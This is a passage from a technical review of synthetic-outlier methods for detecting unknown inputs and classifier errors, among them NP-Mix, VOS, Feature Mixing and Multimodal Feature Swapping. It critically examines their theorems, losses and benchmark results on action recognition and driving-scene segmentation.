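Blends were much more useful than unrelated sentences. But blends alone clearly beat the competing method only when most intents were unknown, and they did worse than it when 75% were known. Intrusion could explain this, because about 112 known intents leave less empty space between them than about 38 do. However, the share of unknown requests in the test also changes, so the comparison can't establish that intrusion is the cause.

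Results on Banking, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 closely related intents, also suggest intrusion. Zhan and colleagues varied the number of blends per batch from 0 to 5,000, alongside 100 known and 100 unrelated sentences. Accuracy was similar over a wide range but dropped sharply at 5,000. They suspect that some blends fell inside known classes. A simpler possible explanation is that, at 5,000 blends, the outlier class had 51 times as many examples as all the known intents together, which could make any classifier reject too many inputs.

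### Mixing only neighbouring classes

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MultiOOD*, try to reduce intrusion by choosing which classes to mix. Their method, NP-Mix, builds outliers for classifiers that recognise actions from several modalities, such as video and optical flow. It joins the features extracted from each modality and averages them over each class to get the class's prototype. For each class, it randomly picks one of the two classes with the nearest prototypes. It then blends the features of one example from the original class with those of one from the chosen class, with λ drawn from Beta(10, 10).

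Mixing each class only with its nearest neighbour helps because no third class's centre can be closer to the midpoint of the blend than the centres of the two mixed classes. If the nearest neighbour's centre is at distance D from the first class's centre, any third centre is at least D from the first. The midpoint is D/2 from the first centre, so by the triangle inequality it is at least D/2 from the third.

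This guarantee doesn't extend to the second-nearest neighbour. If cars, pedestrians and cyclists are in a row, cyclists are the cars' second-nearest neighbour, and pedestrians are directly between them. Dong and colleagues use two neighbours in their main experiments. They also tried one, three and four, and found improvements over ordinary training in every case.

NP-Mix has no outlier class. It splits the blended features back into a video part and a flow part and passes each to a classifier for that modality alone. The loss then rewards two properties:

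- high entropy in both predictions, which means spreading the probability over many classes, as the uniform target in outlier exposure does;
- a large difference between the two predictions.

These aims partly conflict, because two uniform predictions are identical. With 25 classes, the two terms add up to −3.22 if both predictions are uniform. If the video prediction is spread evenly over 12 classes and the flow prediction over the other 13, they add up to −3.52, which is better. So the loss is lower when the two predictions are spread over different classes.

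Dong and colleagues reward disagreement between the video and flow predictions because they saw more of it on real unknown inputs. On HMDB51, a set of short clips of human actions, the average difference was 0.63 for known actions and 1.42 for unknown ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), therefore trains the two modalities' predictions to differ on ordinary training examples too. Both still have to predict the right class, but they should spread the remaining probability differently.

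At test time, the confidence score normally comes from a third classifier, which uses the combined features. The NP-Mix loss does not train this classifier on outliers directly, so they can affect its score only through the shared feature extractors.

### Sampling outliers instead of mixing examples

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, samples outliers from a distribution fitted to each class instead of mixing examples. It takes features from the layer just before the final scores and treats those of each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. It estimates the means and covariance from 1,000 examples per class and updates them during training. It then draws 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

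In the two-dimensional example, the least likely of 10,000 points is typically about 4.3 standard deviations (2.15 units) from its class centre, in a random direction. No car outlier at that distance lands on another class when the pedestrians are at (2, 3), but about 15% land on the pedestrians when they are at (2, 0), because VOS requires only that a point be unlikely for the class it came from. Sampling can therefore cause intrusion too, though less often than mixing does in this example.

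In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, however, a typical example is already about 32 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 is only about 34 away, so VOS outliers can be quite close to ordinary examples. Plots by Dong and colleagues show that outliers from VOS stay near the known data, as do those from NPOS, a later sampling method that drops the Gaussian assumption. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) places geometric constraints on artificial outliers.

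VOS trains the network with an energy score. For logits f_c, the energy is

E = −log Σ_c exp(f_c),

which is low when at least one class has a high logit. A small additional network turns the energy into a probability that the input is known. Training raises this probability for real examples and lowers it for outliers.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, in which a network finds and classifies each object in a photograph. They trained on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC and used photographs of other objects from COCO as unknowns. AUROC was 83.7% with the energy score and no outliers, and 88.7% with VOS. Outlier exposure with real photographs reached 90.2%, so VOS achieved most of that improvement without extra data.

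Putting the VOS outliers in an extra class raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3% and made the network slightly worse at detecting known objects. In OpenMix, by contrast, the outlier class was essential for detecting errors. OpenMix gives that class only part of each blend's label, while this version of VOS assigns each outlier to it entirely.

### How much the outliers add

Dong and colleagues compared NP-Mix with random mixup, VOS and NPOS on HMDB51, treating 25 actions as known and 26 as unknown. They ran all four methods together with A2D, so measuring what the outliers add requires a comparison with A2D alone, which they report among their main results. The table gives FPR95 for unknown actions under four confidence scores. Energy and GEN use the classifier's output, KNN uses the distance to training examples in feature space, and VIM uses both features and output.

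| Training | Energy | GEN | KNN | VIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 36.8 |
| A2D, no outliers | 39.2 | 38.6 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| A2D and random mixup | 42.3 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| A2D and VOS | 37.7 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| A2D and NPOS | 43.1 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 37.7 |
| A2D and NP-Mix | 36.4 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that every kind of outlier helps, based on a comparison with ordinary training. Compared with A2D alone, however, random mixup and NPOS made detection worse under all four scores, and VOS made it worse under two. NP-Mix improved detection under two scores and slightly worsened it under the other two. On average, it lowered FPR95 by 1 point and raised AUROC by 0.3 points.

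The paper's most striking result also comes mainly from A2D. On UCF101, a larger set of action clips, A2D alone reduced FPR95 for one score from 32.1% to 12.5%, and adding NP-Mix reduced it to 10.7%.

The gap between random mixup and NP-Mix is larger, averaging about 4 points of FPR95. This supports the idea that the choice of partners matters, although NP-Mix's concentrated mixing weights might also contribute if the mixup runs used different weights. The full method's improvement over ordinary training held when Dong and colleagues repeated that comparison with three random seeds and five ways of splitting the classes. The comparison between kinds of outlier has no such repeats, so a difference of 1 point may be chance.

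### Features or pixels

Mixing features instead of pixels saves computation and may also produce better outliers. In the CIFAR-100 test by Zhou and colleagues, PROSER reached a macro F1 of 70.7 with feature blends and 64.1 with pixel blends, using the same Beta(2, 2) weights. With Beta(0.4, 0.4), the difference was less than a point. Feature blends thus had a large advantage only when they were far enough from both of the examples they combined.

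Du and colleagues compared more kinds of outlier in their object detection test. Energy without any outliers had an AUROC of 83.7%.

| Outliers | AUROC for unknown objects (%) |
|---|---|
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.7 |
| Pixel mixup, two settings | 61.2 and 64.0 |
| Real features with added noise | 68.0 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |

Pixel mixup hurt performance badly, and generated images did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, generated images gave an AUROC of 89.6% on one network but 54.1% on another, while VOS stayed above 94% on both. Not all outliers made in feature space were useful, however. Adding a little noise to real features did almost as much harm as pixel mixup, probably because many of the resulting features still looked like the known objects. Features made only of noise worked far better.

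Also, the outliers may not explain the whole difference. Du and colleagues say that all the variants used the same loss, but also that the pixel methods pushed predictions towards a uniform distribution, which VOS does not do. That could explain part of the gap. *Know Your Space* (2022) also studies how to construct outliers for medical OOD detectors, and adds artificial inliers.

The advantage of blending features looks much smaller for detecting errors, where it raised OpenMix's AUROC by only 0.4 points. However, one half of each OpenMix blend comes from an outside photograph, so the result may not apply to blends of two known classes.

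### Artificial features for detecting errors

The results for PROSER, NP-Mix and VOS concern unknown inputs, and the same outliers may not help detect a classifier's mistakes. A blend of the features of a cyclist and a pedestrian may closely resemble those of a person pushing a bicycle, so training the network to reject the blend should lower its confidence on that person. This improves the ranking of predictions by confidence only if confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones.

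In *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use artificial features to detect errors directly. Three of them also worked on OpenMix. A vision-language model turns images and text into features in a shared space, so it can classify a photograph by finding the class description that matches it best. These descriptions, called prompts, can be adjustable lists of numbers. The method, FSMisD, learns the prompts from a few labelled examples per class, which avoids training a whole network from scratch.

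FSMisD generates pseudo-features and adds a "negative loss" that pushes the class prompts away from them. An image whose features are close to a pseudo-feature should then match every class less closely and get a lower confidence score. Zeng and colleagues intend this to reduce overconfidence. It can improve failure detection only if the pseudo-features are closer to the images the model gets wrong than to those it gets right.

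## Swapping features between modalities to imitate unknown classes

Feature Mixing needs only one example, as long as it has two modalities. It swaps some of the example's video features with some of its optical-flow features and treats the result as an outlier. Mixup and NP-Mix, by contrast, blend two examples, and VOS fits a distribution to many examples of each class. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues used Feature Mixing to teach networks to recognise unknown actions and unknown objects on the road, and detection improved in most of their tests. They also give two theorems to explain why the method works, but Liu and colleagues claim more for the theorems than they prove.

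### How the swap works

Suppose a clip has four video features and four flow features:

video = (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7)

flow = (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5)

The method has one setting, N, which is the number of positions to exchange. With N = 1, it picks one random position in each list, say the second video feature (0.1) and the fourth flow feature (0.5), and exchanges their values:

video′ = (0.9, **0.5**, 0.4, 0.7)

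flow′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, **0.1**)

The method then joins the two lists into an outlier of eight numbers. The original clip stays in the training data with its usual label. For larger N, the method draws N different positions in each list and pairs them in the order it drew them.

The two positions in a pair are unrelated. For example, the second video feature might respond to vertical edges and the fourth flow feature to fast movement, so swapping them puts a movement value in the position the classifier uses for edges. A real clip of a known action is unlikely to produce the resulting combination of features.

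Even a real clip of an unknown action is unlikely to produce scrambled features, because the extractors still put its features in their proper places. Feature Mixing therefore works only if training a classifier to be less confident on scrambled features also makes it less confident on unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' failed attempt with noisy images showed that this can't be assumed.

Feature Mixing also works for segmentation, which assigns a class to every point in a scene. The camera and the LiDAR each supply a grid of features, with one list of numbers at each location. The method chooses once, at random, which positions in the lists to swap, then swaps them between the two grids at every location. This turns the whole scene into outliers in a single operation.

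With three modalities, the first modality's values can go to the second, the second's to the third, and the third's back to the first. With only one modality, the method splits the feature vector in half and swaps values between the halves.

### The entropy loss

Feature Mixing has no outlier class. It trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it sees an outlier. The full loss for detecting unknown actions is

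L = L_cls + γ L_ent, where L_ent = Σ_c p_c log p_c.

L_cls is the cross-entropy on real examples, p_c is the probability the classifier assigns to class c for an outlier, and γ is a weight. L_ent is the negative entropy, so minimising it maximises entropy. With three classes, L_ent is −1.10 for a uniform prediction and −0.39 for a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

Outlier exposure also aims for a uniform prediction, but its gradient differs from that of the entropy loss when the classifier is very confident. The gradient of each loss with respect to the top class's logit measures how strongly training lowers that logit. If the top class has a probability of 0.90 and the other two share the rest equally, the gradient is 0.26 for the entropy loss and 0.57 for outlier exposure. At a probability of 0.998, it falls to 0.014 for the entropy loss but rises to 0.66 for outlier exposure. The entropy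 loss therefore does little to correct the classifier's most overconfident predictions on outliers.

The action tests use energy as the confidence score, which the loss also doesn't directly control. Entropy depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 give a uniform prediction with an energy of −6.1. Lower energy indicates a known input, so this prediction looks more like a known input than a confident one with logits 5, 0 and 0, whose energy is −5.0. In practice the choice of score seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues compared five scores on street scenes, including energy and MSP, and FPR95 stayed between 31.8% and 33.0%.

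### Are the outliers unlikely?

The first theorem claims that the outliers lie in low-likelihood regions of the known data. Its proof uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point x is from the mean μ, relative to the spread of the data:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If each modality has d features, the average of D² over ordinary examples is 2d, which is 1 per dimension.

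Swapping changes the distance in two ways. First, it shifts the mean. If the two modalities have means μ_c and μ_l, the proof gives the average shift as

Δμ = (N/d) × [μ_l − μ_c ; μ_c − μ_l],

so it grows with N and with the difference between the modalities. Second, swapping gives the outliers a different covariance, Σₒ. Their average squared distance is

tr(Σ⁻¹Σₒ) + Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is positive if the mean has moved, so what remains is to show that the first is at least 2d.

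In an example with one feature per modality, the video feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the flow feature has mean 3 and variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The average squared distance for ordinary examples is 2. After a swap, the value in the video position has variance 4 instead of the usual 1, which contributes 4/1 to the average, while the flow position contributes 1/4. The sum rises from 2 to 4.25 because the increase at the video position is larger than the decrease at the flow position. The shift in means adds another 5, so the outliers have an average squared distance of 9.25.

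For variances a and b, the excess from the covariance term is (b − a)²/(ab), which can't be negative. Liu and colleagues extend this to many features by assuming that Σ is diagonal, so the features are uncorrelated. Their calculation doesn't describe swaps of correlated features, although they call the assumption fully general because rotating the axes makes any covariance matrix diagonal. Each rotated axis combines many of the original features, while Feature Mixing swaps the original features themselves.

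The proof also swaps features only between matching positions, so the flow feature at position 7, for example, goes into position 7 of the video features, whereas the algorithm picks positions in the two modalities independently. A revised version of the proof uses separate masks for the two modalities but still copies each value from the same position in the other modality. Because the masks differ, this duplicates some values and loses others, so it isn't a swap.

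A different argument closes both gaps. An exchange only rearranges the numbers in the joined vector, so for any choice of positions, the covariance matrices before and after have the same determinant. The eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹Σₒ are therefore positive and their product is 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their sum, which is the trace, is at least 2d. This holds for any correlations and any choice of positions, provided Σ is invertible. The outliers are therefore farther from the mean on average, unless the swaps leave the means and covariances unchanged.

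A larger average distance is still weaker than low likelihood, for three reasons:

- The proof gives no minimum size for the increase. For Gaussian features with the 4,352 dimensions of the action tests, D² averages 4,352 and has a standard deviation of about 93 among ordinary examples. An increase of 20 would satisfy the theorem, but the outliers would be almost indistinguishable from known data by this measure.
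- The step from distance to likelihood assumes Gaussian features. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, found strong variations in the length of feature vectors in image networks, which they take as a sign of severe violations of this assumption.
- The theorem treats all the classes as a single cloud. In the earlier example of two classes centred at −2 and 2, a single Gaussian fitted to both would make 0 the most likely value, although few examples are there. Conversely, an outlier can be far from the overall mean and still land inside a known class.

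The theorem therefore doesn't rule out intrusion. Liu and colleagues claim that Feature Mixing avoids it, and support this with a t-SNE plot in which the outliers cover a wide area away from the known data. But t-SNE reduces thousands of dimensions to two and often distorts distances, so the plot is weak evidence.

### How far an outlier moves

The second theorem limits how far an outlier can be from the example it came from:

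‖Fₒ − F‖ ≤ √(2N) × δ.

F is the original joined vector, Fₒ is the outlier, and δ is the largest difference between any video feature and any flow feature in that example. The swap changes 2N numbers, each by at most δ, so the sum of the squared changes is at most 2Nδ². Because δ covers every possible pair of positions, this proof also holds for the algorithm.

In the four-number example, δ is 0.7 and the bound is √2 × 0.7, or 0.99. The actual distance is 0.57, because the two numbers each changed by 0.4.

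Liu and colleagues argue that the bound stays small, and the outlier therefore keeps the original's meaning, because N is much smaller than the number of features. But N isn't much smaller in their own experiments. In the action tests, N is 512, so the bound is 32δ and the swap replaces about a quarter of the roughly 2,000 features in each modality. Swapping 2,048 positions, or nearly everything, would only double the bound to 64δ. In segmentation, N is 10 and the joined vectors have 48 numbers, so the swap replaces 20 of the 48.

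Even a small bound would need to be compared with the distances between classes. If cyclists and pedestrians were 5δ apart, an outlier could move 32δ and land well beyond both classes or on the wrong one. The bound also depends on a single extreme feature, which can make δ much larger than a typical change.

According to the two theorems, a larger N shifts the mean further from the known data but loosens the limit on how far each outlier can move. Neither theorem identifies a good value of N. In practice, performance doesn't seem very sensitive to the choice. On HMDB51, with clips from Kinetics-600 as the unknowns, Feature Mixing beat ordinary training at every N tested. On street scenes, FPR95 was 38.6%, 38.1% and 37.2% for N of 8, 10 and 12, although these values of N cover a narrow range.

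### Detecting unknown actions

For action recognition, Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset from MultiOOD and used four others as unknowns. Dong and colleagues assembled MultiOOD, a collection of video datasets, to test OOD detection with several modalities. They removed overlapping classes, which left 43 known actions when HMDB51 was the training set. The table gives averages over the four unknown datasets, in percent.

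| Training | FPR95, HMDB51 known | AUROC, HMDB51 known | FPR95, Kinetics-600 known | AUROC, Kinetics-600 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.73 | 92.60 | 61.98 | 75.07 |
| Mixup | 24.67 | 93.96 | 57.73 | 76.11 |
| VOS | 29.36 | 93.25 | 56.94 | 77.63 |
| NPOS | 24.91 | 93.52 | 56.26 | 78.04 |
| NP-Mix | 22.72 | 93.89 | 55.31 | 79.09 |
| Feature Mixing | 20.01 | 94.17 | 54.75 | 79.23 |

Feature Mixing had the best average in every column and barely affected accuracy on known actions. With HMDB51 as the known data, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. With Kinetics-600, it rose from 73.1% to 73.7%.

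Detection improved on average, but not on every dataset. With HMDB51 as the known data, FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 16.0% on HAC, a dataset of actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, and from 44.9% to 34.3% on UCF101. On EPIC-Kitchens, however, it rose from 8.1% to 10.2%, and AUROC fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. These are kitchen clips filmed from the wearer's point of view, and the ordinary classifier already recognised most of them as unfamiliar. Mixup, VOS and NPOS raised FPR95 further, to between 13% and 15%, while NP-Mix reduced it to 7.0%. Training on artificial outliers can therefore make a classifier worse at detecting unknown inputs that were already easy to detect.

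With Kinetics-600 as the known data, Feature Mixing was only 0.56 points ahead of NP-Mix on FPR95 and 0.14 points ahead on AUROC. The results include no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. More than half of the unknown clips would still pass a threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the outliers. Liu and colleagues used Dong and colleagues' training framework but replaced its outlier generator. That framework normally includes A2D, which trains for disagreement between modalities. The loss in the 2025 paper has no A2D term for this task, but the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues reports exactly the same NP-Mix figures, including the accuracy of 86.89%, under the label "A2D+NP-Mix". If this label is right, the Feature Mixing runs probably used A2D too, and A2D accounts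 for an unknown part of the drop from 29.73% to 20.01%.

Comparing Feature Mixing with NP-Mix is safer because only the outlier generator should differ. On HMDB51, Feature Mixing is better by 2.7 points of FPR95 and 0.3 points of AUROC.

The unknown clips come from different datasets than the known ones, so they differ in how they were filmed as well as in what they show. Dong and colleagues call this far-OOD and offer a harder near-OOD test, which splits the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. The far-OOD results for Feature Mixing don't measure how well it would detect a new action in otherwise familiar footage.

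### Detecting unknown objects on the road

The evidence from segmentation is stronger, because Liu and colleagues ran Feature Mixing both with and without A2D. They used camera and LiDAR data from three datasets. They treated all vehicles as unknown in SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, which were recorded on real streets. For the third, CARLA-OOD, they used a driving simulator to place 34 kinds of unexpected object in front of a car, in 245 scenes with varied weather.

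They added Feature Mixing to three kinds of training. Late fusion joins the camera and LiDAR features before classifying each point. A2D adds a goal that rewards disagreement between the modalities, while xMUDA adds the opposite goal, pulling each modality's prediction towards the combined one. Each cell below gives FPR95 in percent, first without Feature Mixing and then with it.

| Training | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | CARLA-OOD |
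|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 53.4 → 38.1 | 47.6 → 40.5 | 98.8 → 25.9 |
| xMUDA | 55.4 → 36.6 | 44.3 → 39.5 | 97.0 → 30.4 |
| A2D | 49.0 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 32.9 | 98.0 → 26.0 |

In all nine comparisons, FPR95 fell by at least 4.8 points and AUROC rose. Feature Mixing helped whether the rest of the training encouraged the modalities to agree or to disagree, so the gain doesn't depend on A2D.

Feature Mixing also beat the other outlier generators that Liu and colleagues tried with late fusion. Mixup gave an FPR95 of 52.0% on SemanticKITTI, 42.9% on nuScenes and 99.2% on CARLA-OOD, so it helped little or not at all on two of the three datasets. NP-Mix gave 48.6%, 41.7% and 41.8%. Feature Mixing's lead over NP-Mix was large on SemanticKITTI and CARLA-OOD but only about one point on nuScenes, where its AUROC was two points higher.

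The largest improvement, a drop in FPR95 from 98.83% to 25.85% on CARLA-OOD, partly reflects a very poor starting point. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so at that threshold the late-fusion network did worse than guessing. AUROC rose from 57.2% to 93.0%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when false alarms are common, rose only from 20.6% to 33.4%. A car using this detector would still get many false alarms. The dataset is also small, and three of its five simulated maps also appear in the training data, so much of the background was familiar.

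Liu and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the two real datasets, which is that vehicles appear in the training scenes. The loss ignores the vehicles' points, but the network still processes them and may learn something about vehicles, so they aren't truly unknown. This was one reason for building CARLA-OOD.

Liu and colleagues also withheld other groups of classes from SemanticKITTI to check that the result didn't depend on withholding vehicles. They used A2D throughout and compared training without synthetic outliers to training with outliers from NP-Mix or Feature Mixing.

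| Unknown classes | A2D alone, FPR95 (%) | With NP-Mix | With Feature Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground (road, pavement, parking) | 71.2 | 53.6 | 36.3 |
| Structures (such as buildings) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 18.1 |
| Nature (vegetation, trunks, terrain) | 38.0 | 30.9 | 20.6 |

The order was the same each time. A deployed network would normally be trained to label the ground, but the test suggests that Feature Mixing isn't tuned to one kind of unknown.

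Feature Mixing had little effect on ordinary segmentation. Liu and colleagues measured this with mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the predicted and true regions of each known class. With late fusion, mIoU fell from 61.4% to 61.2% on SemanticKITTI and rose by about a point on nuScenes. The largest loss, 1.6 points, came from adding Feature Mixing to A2D on SemanticKITTI.

Most of the benefit on SemanticKITTI disappeared with only one modality. With LiDAR alone, splitting the features in half and swapping between the halves reduced FPR95 only from 47.0% to 46.4%, although AUROC rose from 85.8% to 88.8%. NP-Mix did worse on both measures. This fits the idea that the mismatch between two modalities matters, but the LiDAR-only network started from a different baseline, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

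### Speed

Feature Mixing is fast because it only copies numbers. The table lists the earlier timings for 2,048 action outliers alongside those that Liu and colleagues measured for segmentation, where each method made one outlier per location on a 256 by 352 grid.

| Method | Actions (seconds) | Segmentation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Feature Mixing | 0.058 | 0.013 |
| NP-Mix | 0.545 | 4.81 |
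| VOS | 152.05 | 61.49 |

The paper's claimed speedup of 10 to 370 times is relative to NP-Mix and covers only generating outliers, not all of training. Saving half a second per 2,048 outliers makes little difference for action recognition, but for segmentation the time saved can determine whether a method is usable. Making one such grid for each of the 28,130 training frames in nuScenes would take about 38 hours per pass through the data with NP-Mix and about six minutes with Feature Mixing. Liu and colleagues left VOS out of the segmentation tests because it was too slow.

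### Random positions and independent tests

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the positions at random is a limitation. Some swaps may exchange two similar values and barely change the example, while others may replace the features that matter most for its class, yet all get the same uniform target. If N is small, a swap that leaves a cyclist's features almost intact still trains the classifier to assign them equal probability for every class, which could lower its confidence on real cyclists.

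No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results, although Liu and colleagues have released their code and the CARLA-OOD dataset. The one clear successor, Multimodal Feature Swapping, comes from largely the same group. In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "feature mixing" differently, for combining features from different layers of one pretrained transformer to compute a better OOD score. Their method creates no outliers, so its results don't show whether swapping between modalities works.

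## Swapping feature blocks to imitate a classifier's errors

Multimodal Feature Swapping (MFS) swaps one block of neighbouring features between an example's two modalities, whereas Feature Mixing swaps scattered features. MFS also replaces Feature Mixing's uniform target with a label split between the true class and an outlier class. OpenMix splits labels this way too, but it needs outside photographs and MFS does not.

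In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues combine MFS with the Adaptive Confidence Loss (ACL), which penalizes the model when its combined prediction is less confident than the prediction from a single modality. They call the full training method Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR).

### How the swap works

For each clip, MFS draws a block length n at random between 32 and 256. It picks one random starting position in the video features and another in the optical-flow features, then exchanges the n values from those positions on. A small example has six features per modality, a block length of 2, and blocks that start at the second video feature and the fourth flow feature:

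video = (0.9, **0.1, 0.4**, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6)

flow = (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, **0.5, 0.9**, 0.1)

After the exchange, the outlier is

video′ = (0.9, **0.5, 0.9**, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6)

flow′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, **0.1, 0.4**, 0.1).

As with Feature Mixing, the original clip stays in the training data unchanged. The outlier's label depends on the length of the block:

(1 − λ) × true class + λ × outlier class, where λ = n/256.

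The table shows this for the shortest, average and longest blocks, assuming the joined features have 4,352 numbers, as in the group's 2025 action tests. Each swap changes 2n of them.

| Block length n | Features changed | Label for the true class | Label for the outlier class (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 144 | 6.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 11.8% | 0 | 1 |

Even the longest block changes only half as many features as Feature Mixing did in the 2025 tests, where Liu and colleagues swapped 512 positions. The label changes much more than the features. At n = 256, 88% of the features still come from the original clip, but the true class has no share of the label. About one swap in nine has a λ above 0.9.

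### The soft label and the test-time rule

At n = 144, the loss on the outlier is

−0.44 log p_y − 0.56 log p_{C+1},

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_{C+1} that of the outlier class. The loss is lowest when these probabilities are 0.44 and 0.56, which leaves nothing for the other known classes.

The confidence score for such an input depends on whether the softmax includes the outlier class at test time. If it does, the top known class has a probability of 0.44, so the system would probably reject the input. If the softmax covers only the known classes, the same logits give the true class a probability of 0.44/0.44, or 1. A real network won't fit the label perfectly, but the result is similar. If it assigns 0.43 to the true class, 0.55 to the outlier class and 0.02 to everything else, the confidence is 0.43 with the outlier class included and 0.96 without it.

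The OpenMix paper leaves the same question open. Liu and colleagues write only that they evaluate on the original C classes and take the largest probability among them, which fits either rule. Their code, for which they name a repository, would show which rule they used.

In the supplement, Liu and colleagues argue that training on the soft labels ensures lower confidence on outliers than on normal features. This follows only if the softmax includes the outlier output.

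They also report that swapping lowered confidence by 0.1 on average. The average label assigns 0.44 to the true class, so a network that fitted the labels should lose about half its confidence on outliers if the confidence score includes the outlier output. The reported drop may be much smaller because the score excludes that output, the network fits the labels only loosely, or the measurement comes from a network trained without MFS.

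### Soft labels can damage the ranking

Label smoothing is an older kind of soft label, which moves a share α of every training label from the true class to all K classes equally. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, followed up the finding by Zhu and colleagues that label smoothing can make errors harder to detect. (Selective classification is another name for classification with a reject option.) They trained two networks on ImageNet and one on labelled street scenes, changing only α between runs. Rejection got worse as α increased. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly everything to keep errors to at most 1% of accepted answers.

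The problem also grew when the images were less familiar. Xia and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10%, or 9,088 images. The network without smoothing made 168 errors, compared with 470 when α was 0.1 and 905 when α was 0.3.

This may seem odd, because smoothing every label equally doesn't change their order. The explanation that Xia and colleagues propose lies in the gradients. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

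α × (1 − P_error − 1/K),

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and α is 0.1. A prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong gets an extra push of 0.095, while one with a 60% chance gets only 0.040. If both started with the same confidence, the likely error now ranks higher.

In networks trained with label smoothing, errors therefore tend to have a larger top logit than correct answers with the same MSP. Logit normalisation uses this difference by dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size, which lowers the score of predictions with large logits. It recovered much of the lost performance in smoothed networks and made little difference to ordinary ones.

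MFS doesn't smooth the labels of real clips, so this harm doesn't carry over directly, but a similar imbalance can arise on the outliers. Compared with labelling an outlier entirely as its true class, the soft label adds two pushes of size λ, one lowering the true class's logit and the other raising the outlier logit. The network's top logit therefore gets pushed down when its top class is the true one, but gets no extra push when its top class is wrong, because the push down still falls on the true class's logit.

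Including the outlier output in the softmax counteracts this, because a higher outlier logit lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers. Without that output, only the unbalanced push remains. Since MFS on its own improved failure detection at its standard setting, any such damage must have been smaller than the benefit.

### Controlling the difficulty

Short swaps produce outliers that resemble known clips, and longer swaps make them easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues show this with t-SNE plots for blocks of 96, 128, 256 and 512 features, in which the outliers move away from the known clips as the blocks grow. MFS draws a new length for every outlier, so the classifier trains on outliers of varying difficulty, whereas Feature Mixing uses a fixed number of swaps.

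The label is meant to match the damage, but it does so only roughly. If the differences between exchanged values are similar throughout the vector, the squared distance from the original clip grows in proportion to n, so the distance grows with √n. Going from 32 to 256 features then moves the outlier about 2.8 times as far, while λ becomes eight times as large. Swaps of the same length also get the same λ even when they do very different amounts of damage. For example, a swap changes almost nothing if both blocks contain mostly values near zero.

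Liu and colleagues varied the maximum block length, n_max, on HMDB51, using MFS without ACL. The last column gives the excess AURC, calculated with the approximation by Geifman and colleagues.

| Training | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.28 | 52.07 | 86.20 | 29.56 | 19.6 |
| MFS, n_max = 128 | 88.27 | 49.57 | 86.66 | 29.08 | 19.8 |
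| MFS, n_max = 256 | 90.55 | 46.22 | 86.43 | 25.11 | 15.5 |
| MFS, n_max = 512 | 90.98 | 43.90 | 85.97 | 25.34 | 15.0 |

They chose 256 as the best balance. A maximum of 512 gave marginally better ranking but marginally lower accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 877 clips, of which each network got about 120 wrong. At the 95% threshold, the network with ordinary training accepts 63 errors and the three versions of MFS accept 58, 55 and 54, so 256 and 512 differ by only one clip on this measure.

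With a maximum of 128, MFS didn't improve the ranking, possibly because the outliers were too close to real clips. But λ is n divided by n_max, so changing the maximum also changes the labels. A swap of 128 features gets a λ of 1 when the maximum is 128, 0.5 when it is 256 and 0.25 when it is 512. In the first case, the classifier learns to call a clip "none of these" after a swap that altered only 6% of its features. Labels that are too harsh for such small changes could also explain the poor result. Separating the two explanations would require varying the block lengths while keeping the same λ for each length.

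### Do the outliers contain conflicting evidence?

Liu and colleagues argue that many errors of multimodal systems come from conflicts between modalities, and that MFS imitates these conflicts. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because both swapped blocks come from the same clip. If the video shows a cyclist, the flow values that move into the video features also come from a cyclist. The values are in the wrong places, but they don't describe a different action.

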